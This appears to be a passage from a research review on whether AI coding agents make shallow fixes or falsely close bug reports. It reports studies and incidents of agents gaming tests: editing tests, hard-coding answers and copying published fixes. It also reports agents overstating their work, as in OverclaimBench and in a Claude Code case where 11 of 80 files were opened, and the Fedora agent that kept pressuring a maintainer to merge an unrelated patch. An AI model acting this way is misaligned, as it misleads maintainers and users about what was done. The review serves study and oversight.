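A sensible mitigation and a shallow fix may have identical code, but they differ in what the agent claims to have done. In the calendar example, it would be a mitigation if the agent made the import screen skip events without an end time, warned the user about each skipped event, and left the report open with a note that the function behind the crash is still faulty. If the agent skipped the events silently and marked the report FIXED, that would be a shallow fix, and the next developer would have no reason to look at the function.

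A resolved count goes up by one for the second version but not for the first. Benchmarks don't reward the honest version either, because they score the patch and ignore any note that comes with it. These studies therefore can't show how many of the incomplete patches the agents had described as incomplete.

### Mistake, inability or shortcut?

You can't tell from the pass rates why an agent stopped at the symptom. In the 100-hour example, a shallow fix was tempting because it took a fifth of the time. Saving time doesn't explain the Matplotlib case, where the agent took 61 steps and edited four files, when the correct change was three lines in a file it had already found. It seems to have misunderstood where the problem was.

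The best evidence for honest error comes from models' written reasoning. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran four open-weight models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which produced 188 incorrect patches. They split the models' reasoning into individual factual claims and checked each against the code, the task description and the library documentation. In one run, the model wrote that the program already handled every numbered email field, when it handled only the first two.

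The researchers traced two thirds of the incorrect patches (127 of 188) to false claims like this. To test the link, they replayed runs and corrected a false claim just before the agent submitted its patch. The agent then repaired the related defect in 89.0% of cases, but only 11.5% of the corrections led to a full solution, often because the patch had other defects.

About 97% of successful runs also contained at least one false claim, so a wrong belief usually did no harm. The models were more often wrong about how the existing code worked (13.5% of such claims) than about what the task required (5.5%). This fits the Matplotlib case, in which the agent understood the complaint but misjudged how the code worked.

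This evidence is limited because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its output. All 188 patches also failed their tests, so they are rejected fixes, and accepted fixes might have different causes. The remaining third could include oversights, tasks beyond the model's ability and deliberate shortcuts.

1Password's experiment suggests that models also fail because they can't write a complete fix, not only because they are mistaken about the cause. Even when the models had accurate information about both the security hole and the fix, 69% of their patches failed. The official fixes for these holes touched several files, functions or code paths, and according to Mierczuk and colleagues, the models often dealt with only some of the vulnerable ones.

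If an agent took a shortcut, the record would show it identifying the root cause, or passing up an obvious chance to look for it, and then patching only what the test was going to check. A model might also learn to make shallow fixes without any such decision. Le and colleagues warn that developers increasingly train models on runs that passed a benchmark, so every wrong patch that passes becomes an example to imitate. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, would similarly expect training that rewards automatic scores to make models better at work that a program can grade than at work it can't, such as clear documentation. A model trained this way could treat symptoms because that has usually been enough to pass.

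## Do agents exploit the success measure or overstate what they did?

To tell exploitation from honest error, researchers need a setting where they control what the agent knows and log everything it does.

Error and exploitation should respond to different changes. An agent that has misread the code should do better once somebody corrects the misreading, as the agents of Wang, Huang and colleagues did. An agent that exploits the measure should behave differently when the shortcut stops working or stops paying, even if it has learned nothing new about the bug. Nobody has to know what the model intended to run this test. Few experiments run it in full, and most rely on one of these signs:

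| Sign | What it rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent passes a test that no honest solution can pass | Ordinary skill | It took the test for a correction to the instructions |
| The agent passes the tests it can see and fails hidden ones | A correct patch | Mistakes in cases that the visible tests leave out |
| The agent's report contradicts the log of its actions | Lack of information, since the log was available to the agent | Losing track of a long task, or a stock closing phrase |

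### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took tasks from two coding benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the task descriptions. In their simplest example, an agent must write a function that recognises prime numbers, but the altered test passes only if the function rejects 7. A correct function fails that test, so an agent that passes must have departed from the description.

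The researchers made two versions of each task. The "one-off" version changes the expected answer in a single test. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a copy that requires a different answer. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations, and for the SWE-bench tasks the researchers discarded any altered tests that the reference patch or an empty patch could pass. Agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten submissions, with feedback after each failure. The researchers told them not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description.

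GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, it passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that returned a special answer whenever it detected a test.

A few of the one-off passes may be honest mistakes, because an agent could assume that one odd expected value was a detail the description had left out. That explanation is much less plausible for the conflicting tasks, where the tests contradict each other. Misunderstanding the bug also doesn't explain why an agent would edit a test after being told not to. These results are the clearest evidence that agents sometimes exploit the measure.

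How often agents cheat depends heavily on the set-up. With looser prompts, GPT-5 cheated on up to 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The strictest prompt, which told it to stop and explain flawed tests, cut that to 1%. With the same change, the rate for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from over 85% to 33%. The prompt made less difference on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's rate was 54% with the strict prompt and 66% with a looser one.

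Zhong and colleagues also let agents end a run by submitting a phrase that handed a faulty task to a human. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The option gave agents no new information about the code, so error can't explain the drop. The "abstain or fix" prompt in FixedBench had a similar effect. Bug trackers already let agents close a report as "could not reproduce", but a resolved count treats that closure as a success. The equivalent of the researchers' option would be to leave the report open and ask for help.

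Asking an agent not to cheat has a poorer record. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of dangers from advanced AI, reprints a comparison that METR made in 2025:

| Added to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
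| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A statement that researchers will use the result to fight Alzheimer's, and a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

All the rates are multiples of 5%, so METR may have made only about 20 attempts with each prompt, and the differences could be chance. None of them is close to the drop from 92% to 1% with the strict ImpossibleBench prompt. That prompt described the exact problem the agent would meet and gave it something else to do, which may be why it worked better. But the models and tasks differed, and METR's figures are now old.

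ImpossibleBench, which tested models from 2025, shows what agents do when they can't score honestly, but it doesn't measure how often they face that situation. A coding agent on a live tracker is in a similar position whenever it can't repair a bug and its instructions tell it to resolve the report anyway.

### Passing only the tests in view

Hidden tests can reveal shortcuts on tasks that can be solved honestly. SpecBench consists of 30 large programming tasks, from data parsers to operating-system kernels. Agents can see one set of tests but not a second set, which simulates real use. *Do coding agents actually work or just trick the tests?* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports that every frontier model did about as well as possible on the visible tests and systematically failed hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table that stored the answers to the test cases.

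An agent can't produce 2,900 lines of stored answers just by misreading a specification. But some of the failures Zhao and colleagues describe are subtle bugs. An honest programmer who overlooks an unusual input produces the same kind of gap, so the gap overstates how much agents exploit the measure.

Some behaviour fits neither category well. Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes agents that reason about which tests an evaluation will probably run, write a couple of easy tests, and declare the task done as soon as those pass. They don't tamper with anything. In the calendar example, an agent could write a test that imports one event without an end time, make the test pass by skipping the event, and stop.

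Fu argues that this isn't reward hacking in the usual sense, because the agent exploits no loophole and does just enough to satisfy the grader it imagines. The behavior would still produce shallow fixes, and a monitor that looks for edited tests would miss them. Fu draws on experience training such agents but gives no rates, so the account can't show whether this behavior is a common cause of shallow fixes.

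### Copying the published fix

SWE-bench and its successors use bugs that developers have already fixed, so the fixes may be on the web. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, examined how often agents look them up. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that an auditing model read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without being told which had passed. In 57% of the runs, the agent had found the merged change or the corrected file online and reproduced it almost word for word. In another 9%, it had taken the fix from the copy of the project's history that came with the task. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix.

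Cursor then removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again.

| Model | Usual set-up | Answers sealed off | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |

Successful runs with a retrieved fix made up about 55 points of Opus 4.8's score (63% of 87.1). If the agent had needed all those lookups, the restrictions would have cut its score to about 32%. The score fell by only 14 points, so the agent could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks without copying a fix. This estimate is rough, because the restrictions may also have blocked documentation that an agent could fairly use.

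Cursor has an interest in the result because it has a competing model and the article recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But it also reported that its own model had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro. The article gives no error rate for the auditing model. It notes that the amount of copying depends on the prompt, and that agents copied more when told to keep working without stopping. Cursor used older copies of the projects that still contained later history, which SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed from their copies.

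Sources disagree about whether copying an existing fix counts as exploitation. NIST, the US standards agency, treats it as a form of cheating, because an agent repairing real software can't see how somebody else will later solve the problem. Le and colleagues saw their agents copy fixes for security bugs, but according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026), they consider it reasonable to search the project's history, since a human developer would also look there. One of their agents fetched the official fix within its first four actions, which made its score meaningless as a test of skill, but it didn't deceive anyone, because its report said it had followed the same approach and cited the page.

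On a live tracker, finding an existing fix would often be good work, so Cursor's rates don't apply there. But one of its cases, based on a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data files, is relevant to false closures. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the machine, which was newer than the code it had to repair and already contained the fix. The bug didn't appear, so the agent concluded that somebody had fixed it and searched for the patch. An agent on a tracker could make the same honest mistake and close the report as "could not reproduce", which would have scored zero on the benchmark.

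### Do more capable models take more shortcuts?

Rogero finds that exploits have become more sophisticated as models have improved, but that the evidence on how often models use them is mixed. Cursor found more copying in newer models, except in OpenAI's GPT series. In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. SpecBench found less reward hacking in more capable models, but METR reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated on the same set-up.

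These results needn't conflict. A better model can solve more tasks honestly, so it has fewer occasions to cheat, but it is also better at finding shortcuts. Which effect is larger would then depend on how hard the tasks are. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which Rogero cites, supports this by finding that models with no exploits on standard tasks may still use them on harder versions. For bug trackers, the risk may therefore be concentrated in the difficult reports.

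Thaman also found that the models wrote an explicit rationale in 72% of the reward-hacking episodes. They often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving, so searching the logs for admissions of cheating may miss it.

### Reports that the log contradicts

A false closure usually comes with a false statement, such as "tested the import with several files, no crash". If the log shows that the agent never started the program, that statement is false even if the bug is fixed. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports an example that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave to Fortune. A user asked Claude Code to go through 80 files, flag the problems and fix what it could. The agent reported that it had finished all 80, but it had opened only 11.

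That story is second-hand, but *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found the same behaviour under controlled conditions. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, gives an agent a large set of files and asks for a one-page review that explains how the agent scoped its work. Three of the five scenarios concern program code, one concerns mathematical proofs, and one asks the agent to plan the next stretch of a software team's work from a backlog of 210 items. Each scenario contains between one and four planted serious defects. Those in the backlog include a leak of customer data and a backup job that reports success while it fails.

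A program checked the log to see which files had reached the agent. It counted a file as "touched" if even one line unique to that file had appeared in the agent's results. Another model then compared the agent's report with this record. Twelve models produced 1,140 runs, with these results:

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 (32%) | 32% |
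| Skipped files and claimed to have read everything | 409 (36%) | 58% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 (19%) | 42% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 (13%) | 77% |

Agents skipped at least one file in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs they misled the user, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning the skipped files. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The backlog of files took up at most 27% of any model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, so the agents didn't skip files for lack of space.

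The agents that admitted a gap in their review missed the most defects, partly because admissions were common in the proof scenario, where the defects were hardest to spot. Still, a team that ranked these runs only by defects found would prefer the agents that falsely claimed a full review to those that admitted a gap.

Smyth and colleagues report that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. This makes miscounting an unlikely explanation, because if agents had merely lost count of a long list, those that skipped most of it should have claimed completeness less often. But it doesn't establish that the agents lied deliberately, since a model that ends every report in the same confident way would produce the same pattern.

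Some false reports do look like honest errors. When Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off a single faulty proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. The model seems to have recognised a familiar argument and described what it expected to find. An agent checking the calendar's import function could make the same mistake, reporting that it handles missing end times because most such functions do.

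Making the agents more thorough reduced the number of misleading reports but did not make the agents more honest about the reviews they left incomplete. In a further experiment with six models, the researchers either forbade or required subagents, helper agents that each take part of the work. Requiring them cut incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that misled the user rose from 81% to 94%. Overall, misleading reports fell from 46% of runs to about 31%.

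Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of a finished task because the grader can't tell a convincing summary from completed work. They also suggest that training tasks may have been so short that models always did what they reported, and so never learned to separate doing a task from reporting it done. They didn't test either explanation. OpenAI has blamed o3's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and it responded by rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models, which came after that change, still misled the user in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

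These rates apply to demanding work. The researchers developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and they used large, scattered collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. An agent told to clear a backlog of 200 bug reports by morning is closer to the experiment than an agent handling one short report, which gives it much less to skip.

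### False reports in ordinary work

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked for similar behaviour in about 8,600 real sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. A language model checked each session for "overselling", meaning overconfident, misleading or false statements by the agent. The model rated a case as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences.

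The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 public sessions, or about 86, and in 0.1% of Transluce's own 3,627, or about four. In one public session, an agent had to convert a set of tests and deleted one that it couldn't convert. The agent noted the deletion in its reasoning, but in its summary it told the user that it had converted the tests and marked that part of the job with a green tick. The false summary probably wasn't a mistake, because the agent had noted the deletion only moments earlier.

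Differences in measurement and tasks help explain the gap between 1.8% here and 80% in OverclaimBench. The 80% covers only runs in which the agent had already skipped files; the rate over all runs is 55%. OverclaimBench also counts failing to mention a single unread file, which would rarely be severe by Zhang's standard. Its tasks are long and tedious, whereas many ordinary sessions are presumably short and have a user watching. The 1.8% cannot be converted into a rate per closed bug, because one session may include several tasks, or none involving a bug.

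The large difference between the public sessions and Transluce's own is harder to interpret because it could reflect the users, the tasks, the models or the instructions. The agent's settings can also matter. Nolan reports that an AMD director audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become lazy and was ending its reasoning early. Anthropic blamed several programming problems, including an attempt to make the model more concise. So if a team sees more hasty closures from one month to the next while its targets stay the same, the product may have changed.

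### Agents with a target to meet

Most of these experiments gave agents a task but no performance target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) adds one. Each scenario sets a key performance indicator, the kind of figure companies use to judge staff, and makes it conflict with an ethical, legal or safety rule. The instructions directly demand the result in one variant and only put the agent under pressure to reach it in the other. For a bug tracker, the first would be "get 40 reports to RESOLVED by Friday" and the second "we rate agents by how many reports they resolve".

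Across 12 models, the share of violations ranged from 0% to 62.8%, and most models were at 25% or higher. Some models later judged their own conduct unethical when shown what they had done, so ignorance of the rule is unlikely to explain their violations. One model had no violations, which shows that a target doesn't make every agent misbehave. But the benchmark applies pressure through instructions rather than by training models on the indicator, and its overall rates can't be converted into a rate of false closures.

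OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, studied o3 during training. According to Rogero, the researchers varied what the model believed the user, the developer and the grader wanted, then watched what it did when those wishes conflicted. It strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training went on. Fu adds that when tests set honesty against finishing the task, a later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader would reward. If the grader counted closures, the same tendency would favour closing bugs that are still there.

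That last step is an inference, because none of these experiments tests it directly. A direct test would give two copies of an agent the same mixture of real and baseless bug reports, reward only one copy for each ticket it closed, and compare their false closures. The planning scenario in OverclaimBench has a backlog but no reward for clearing it, and ImpossibleBench scores patches, so an agent in it gains nothing by declaring that a bug doesn't exist.

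## What happens when agents work on live bug trackers?

Several software projects already let agents research or close bug reports, though the results are harder to judge than those of an experiment. The best-documented case is Next.js, a framework for building websites. Its maintainers closed 1,462 reports in less than a month, most of them with an agent's help.

### How Next.js cleared its backlog

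Users file an average of 36 reports on Next.js each week, and the number of open reports peaked at 3,109 in January 2025. *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* (Hernanz, 2026) describes how the team responded, first with a rule that closed reports after a long period without activity. The rule helped cut the backlog to 2,244 by 10 August 2026, but Hernanz concedes that it also closed some reports the team should have kept open.

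The team then built an agent called closability, which judges whether maintainers can safely close a report. It works in an isolated copy of the project and researches each report in four steps:

1. It reads the discussion and checks whether the team still supports the version in question.
2. It searches for related reports, pull requests, commits, releases and documentation.
3. When necessary, it tries to reproduce the bug on the version in the report, on the latest stable release and on a preview of the next one.
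4. It looks for evidence against its initial conclusion.

The agent then returns a reason for closing, a list of evidence and a confidence score. In Hernanz's sample result, a crash scores 86 because developers have merged a fix and the crash no longer appears on a recent preview version. A failed reproduction alone is not enough for the agent to recommend closing, which is sensible because many bugs that an agent can't reproduce may still be real.

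The agent could not comment, close a report or change the project's code. Maintainers read the evidence and decided what to do. The team also told the agent to ignore any instructions it found in a report, since anyone can file one.

The maintainers needed weeks to review the agent's findings. An investigation took 30 minutes on average and the team ran up to 200 at once, a rate at which the agent could research all 2,244 reports in under six hours. Hernanz writes that most reviews came down to reading the agent's summary and checking the sources it had gathered. A link to a merged pull request is easy to check, but to check a statement that a crash no longer appears, the maintainer has to study the log or run the program again. The agent's model, GPT-5.6 Luna, also had the worst record in OverclaimBench for misleading users about incomplete reviews. The benchmark's tasks were much longer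 than a single bug report, but the result is a reason not to rely on the summary.

### Which closures could be wrong?

The agent gave each closed report a main reason, and each reason can be mistaken in its own way.

| Reason | Reports | Share | How such a closure could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already fixed | 543 | 37% | The fix covers only some cases, or a different bug |
| Duplicate | 278 | 19% | The other report describes a different bug |
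| Expected behaviour | 237 | 16% | The program departs from what its developers intended |
| No longer reproducible | 89 | 6% | The attempt missed whatever triggers the bug |
| Unsupported or obsolete | 66 | 5% | Current versions have the same bug |
| Other | 249 | 17% | Depends on the case |

Only 89 reports fall under "no longer reproducible". Even if half of those bugs were still present, they would make up 3% of all closures.

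Closing a bug as "already fixed" is riskier than it looks. Agents in FixedBench were poor at telling faulty patches from correct ones, so closability might accept a merged pull request that fixed only part of the problem. It guards against this by trying to reproduce the bug, but only when it judges that necessary.

### What three reopenings can show

Before the review began, the team set up a way to undo mistakes. For 14 days after a closure, the person who filed the report, or anyone who had commented on it earlier, could have it reopened automatically. By 4 September, people had reopened 3 of the 1,462 reports (0.2%). Hernanz takes this as a sign that the team got most of the decisions right.

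A reopening rate of 0.2% is far below the 6% in the Apache projects, but it depends on how many people whose reports were wrongly closed came back to object. Three reopenings would point to about 30 false closures (2% of the total) if one in ten of those people objected, or about 150 (10%) if only one in fifty did. All three reopenings may also have been unjustified, in which case the rate would be even weaker evidence about false closures.

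There are several reasons to expect few objections. Some people had filed their reports long before and may have found a workaround or stopped using Next.js. Newcomers may have lacked the confidence to argue, as the Microsoft study suggested. The count also came early, when any report closed after 21 August still had part of its 14 days left.

The team that wanted a smaller backlog also made the decisions and judged the results. Hernanz doesn't say how often maintainers overruled the agent, which would have helped show how accurate it was. Vercel, the company behind Next.js, also makes the agent framework that the team used, so it has an interest in reporting success. The closures may still be right, since the agent's research was fairly thorough and many of the conclusions rest on a fix that anyone can look up.

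The team has since let agents close the clearest cases without a maintainer. Every Monday, closability researches up to 100 reports that have been inactive for at least 30 days. If it gives one a score of 80 or more, another agent looks for evidence that the report should stay open. If that agent also recommends closing, it chooses the reason and writes the comment, and a separate program closes the report, with an initial limit of 25 a week. The 99.8% figure comes from closures that maintainers had approved, so it isn't evidence about closures made without them.

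Next.js still requires a person to review every code change. A false closure is harder to notice than a bad patch, though closing a report seems safer than changing code because a report is easy to reopen.

### Other bots that close reports

OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, uses a bot called ClawSweeper to close issues. BestHub's *AI‑Powered Bot ClawSweeper Closes 4,000 OpenClaw Issues in One Day* reports that the bot runs up to 50 copies of OpenAI's Codex at once. If all 50 ran for the full 24 hours, they would have had an average of at most 18 minutes per closure, and less if they also examined reports that they left open.

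The blog Remote OpenClaw lists five permitted reasons for closing, including that the bot can't reproduce the problem on the current code. Next.js does not accept that reason by itself. The blog praises the list because contributors can tell whether the bot is following its rules, but a bot that is poor at reproducing bugs can follow such a rule and still close real ones. No one seems to have published a count of how many of the 4,000 closures were wrong.

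Simpler bots are common too. The website AI Productivity examined about 26,000 closed reports on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that bots had closed 37.5% as duplicates and 11.6% for inactivity. Those shares don't prove the closures were wrong, since popular products attract many duplicates. AI Productivity warns that people who spend twenty minutes on a detailed report and see a bot close it will stop filing reports. Fewer closures would then be reopened, making the bot appear more accurate than it is.

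### An unsupervised agent at Fedora

In May 2026 an agent caused trouble in the bug tracker of Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), from the news site LWN, reconstructs much of what happened. On 27 May Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance at Fedora, wrote to a contributor whose account had been behaving erratically. He had found dozens of bug reports that the account had assigned to itself after submitting supposedly related patches to other projects.

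The account had also closed reports in ways that would raise a resolved count without helping users:

- **Too early.** Fedora packages software that other projects write, so its users get a repair only when Fedora ships it. The agent closed some reports as soon as it had sent a patch to the original project or that project had merged one. Even a good patch would have left the bug in Fedora at that point.
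- **With an empty explanation.** Some closing comments merely restated the report. Williamson described another as "superficially plausible, but problematic in other ways". It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* adds that the agent had marked some of these reports NOTABUG, the label for behaviour that isn't a fault, in parts of Fedora that the account's owner did not maintain.

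The most serious episode involved Anaconda, Fedora's installer. The agent submitted a patch, claiming it fixed a bug that made installation fail. The patch preserved a kernel boot option, a change that seemed unrelated to the failure. When a maintainer objected, the agent kept replying with generated justifications until the maintainer gave in and merged the patch. The Anaconda team later reverted it, but It's FOSS reports that two related pull requests had already shipped in version 45.5.

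Human review was the main safeguard at Next.js, but it failed at Anaconda, where the agent could contact the maintainer directly and produce arguments faster than a volunteer could check them. Closability, by contrast, could only add its findings to a queue. Williamson suggested similar limits for the Fedora agent, asking that it no longer assign reports, change their state or post confident claims without a person's review.

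It is still unclear who ran the agent, and LWN calls the motive a mystery. The account's owner replied that someone had stolen his credentials. Williamson doubted that the owner had written this message or a later one, because they didn't read like the owner's earlier emails and the GitHub account he now gave as his own was an hour old. The Fedora account had a legitimate history going back to at least 2016. Fedora removed its group privileges, though Williamson said that none of the activity he had seen looked outright malicious. The agent may have had a target for closed bugs, an honest but badly written instruction to help, or some other purpose. The case is therefore evidence of what an unsupervised agent can do to a bug tracker, but not of how a closed-bug target affects agents' behavior.

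### How often merged work needs another fix

There is more evidence about the code agents write than about the bug reports they close or help to close, because GitHub records every pull request. Much of the research uses AIDev, a collection of pull requests that coding agents opened in public projects.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests from five agents and 5,044 from people in the same popular projects to find out how often somebody had to repair the new code within 30 days. They looked for repairs in three steps.

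1. A program found later pull requests in the same project that carried the label "fix" and changed at least one of the same files, ignoring files that change all the time, such as changelogs.
2. Two researchers read 50 of these pairs and decided whether the later change repaired something that the earlier one had introduced. They agreed on 45.
3. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the remaining 4,716 pairs from the descriptions and the changed code. When a researcher checked a sample, 54 of the 60 repairs that the model had identified were genuine, with the same accuracy for agents and people.

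The comparison between agents and people covers only the merges from a shared period that left 30 days to watch for repairs.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| Followed by a possible fix | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| Followed by a verified fix | 3.7% (74) | 2.3% (95) |

Within the same project, the odds that a merge needed a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The margin of error is wide, from 1.10 to 2.39, because the result rests on 169 merges that needed a fix. Agents' merges needed about 13 more fixes per 1,000 than people's.

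Comparing merges within a project removes differences between projects, but not between tasks. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that among agents' merges in the same project, a merge with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix, even after they adjusted for the number of files. The number of commits roughly indicates how hard the work was. If people gave agents harder or easier tasks than they took on themselves, that alone could create or hide a gap of 1.62.

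The gap could also partly reflect how people supervise agents. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review, so some faults that a reviewer would have caught may have surfaced after the merge. Developers who work with agents might also merge quickly and ask for corrections in a new pull request, where others would have revised the original. About 70% of the verified fixes to agents' merges came from the same agent, which fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

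The method is poorly suited to finding shallow fixes. If an agent had patched only the calendar's import screen, a developer who found the cause, perhaps months later, would probably repair it in a different file, and the study would miss that repair. The study's rates are minimums, as the researchers say, and they cover features and other work as well as bug fixes. They are also old, since the agents' merges date from December 2024 to July 2025. Codex and Devin account for nearly all the verified fixes in the comparison.

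### Why maintainers turn fixes down

Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, looked at the fixes that never got that far. Of 3,225 bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude, maintainers or their bots had closed 1,497 (46%) without merging them. It would be easy to read this as a failure rate, but the reasons don't support that. The researchers read 306 of the rejected fixes and sorted them as follows:

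| Reason for rejection | Fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No clear reason | 151 | 49% |
| No longer relevant (inactive, replaced by another fix, low priority) | 76 | 25% |
| Faulty or unsuitable implementation | 31 | 10% |
| The agent failed or reached a usage limit | 26 | 8% |
| Failed automatic tests or broke existing features | 22 | 7% |

The most common reason was inactivity, which accounted for 53 fixes. A good fix that nobody looks at goes into the same total as a bad one, much as a resolved count includes both repairs and false closures. Sorting the cases also took judgement, and the two main readers disagreed on 93 of the 306.

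Even so, maintainers caught some faults that would not show up in a tracker. They rejected 17 fixes as incorrect or incomplete, and one reviewer complained that a pull request "is not doing what it says". An agent that closes a report as "could not reproduce" submits no code for maintainers to review.

### Speed-ups that nobody measured

Performance bugs are a good way to test whether a merge means the bug was fixed, because researchers can time the program before and after the fix. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,262 performance fixes by six agents. Maintainers had merged 57% of the fixes they had reached a decision on. Only 11% of the fixes came with a performance test or benchmark.

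One of the better cases comes from the scheduling program Cal.com. Devin reported cutting a calculation with hundreds of date ranges from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds, and it added a test with a time limit. One maintainer suggested a stricter limit, and another approved the change. The pull request was merged 1.1 hours after Devin opened it, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

Qi and colleagues did repeat such measurements for 30 merged fixes. Of these, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 fell short of it, and 9 produced no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The 9 failures are in one sense worse than shallow fixes, which at least remove the symptom. The program was still slow, but a tracker would have listed the bug as FIXED.

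The sample is small and includes only fixes that changed a test, so 9 in 30 is not a rate for all merged performance fixes. The researchers also ran 23 rejected fixes whose claims they could test, and the claims held up for only 6. The two results are not directly comparable, because the researchers tested the rejected fixes less rigorously, with only three runs each and mostly on workloads that an agent had built. The difference is therefore only weak evidence that maintainers pick the better fixes.

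### Was anyone rewarded for the count?

Next.js was trying to reduce its number of open issues, and Hernanz celebrated the number of closures in the post's title. The agent received no signal of success or failure when it recommended a closure, so any pressure from the count fell on the maintainers, who made the final decision. The new automatic system has a weekly maximum, which is nearly the opposite of a target.

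Nobody knows what instructions the Fedora agent had. The attention ClawSweeper attracted for its 4,000 closures isn't evidence that OpenClaw trained or chose the bot for its speed. The pull-request studies pool hundreds of projects with no record of which set targets, so they can't separate the effect of a reward from ordinary mistakes.

Merges may still reward an agent by making maintainers more likely to accept its later fixes. Qi and colleagues found that maintainers accepted between 31% and 37% of performance fixes from agents with little or no record of success in the project, and 70% from agents with a good record. They detected no comparable difference between fixes that came with tests or measurements and fixes that didn't. The agents with good records may have been better suited to those projects. But if maintainers trust agents because of past merges, even a merged fix that never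 made the program faster makes the agent's next fix more likely to be accepted.

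## How can a closure be checked before it counts?

A team that counts closures needs evidence for each one, because a bug can remain after a merge or a closing comment. An agent that closes a report as "could not reproduce" should show that it would have seen the bug if it were there, and one that claims a fix should show that its change removed the cause.

In an invented example, a user of a program for reading log files reports, "Version 4.1 crashes on Windows when I open a file over 2 GB." The user's file is 3 GB. An agent on a Linux machine builds the latest code, opens a 5 MB sample, sees no crash and closes the report as "could not reproduce".

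The bug is real and comes from storing the size of a file in a C number type called "long". On 64-bit Linux a long has 64 bits, enough for any file, but on Windows it has 32 bits and can't exceed 2,147,483,647, one byte short of 2 GB. The size of a 3 GB file therefore comes out negative, and the program crashes when it tries to allocate a negative amount of memory. The crash requires both Windows and a large file, and the agent had neither.

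### What "could not reproduce" should rest on

The agent should first test the reported version in the reported environment, here version 4.1 on Windows with a file over 2 GB, and only then the current version. If the old version crashes, the agent's set-up can trigger the bug, so the lack of a crash on the current version is evidence that the bug is gone. Next.js's agent tries several versions for similar reasons.

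| Version 4.1 on Windows | Current version on Windows | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Crash | The bug is real and still there |
| Crash | No crash | The bug seems to be gone, and the agent should find out why |
| No crash | Crash | The bug may be newer than the report suggests, or intermittent |
| No crash | No crash | The set-up may be unable to trigger the bug |

A closure is supported only if the crash occurs on 4.1 and then doesn't occur on the current version. If the bug is intermittent, the agent has to test both versions many times.

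The agent also needs a record of its commands, the versions and files it used, and the output. The harness should save this record automatically, because agents in OverclaimBench often claimed work that did not match their logs. A reviewer who sees "Linux" and "5 MB" in the log can quickly spot the mistake. Such evidence can also reverse a rejection, as it did for the four reports that Ran and colleagues resubmitted.

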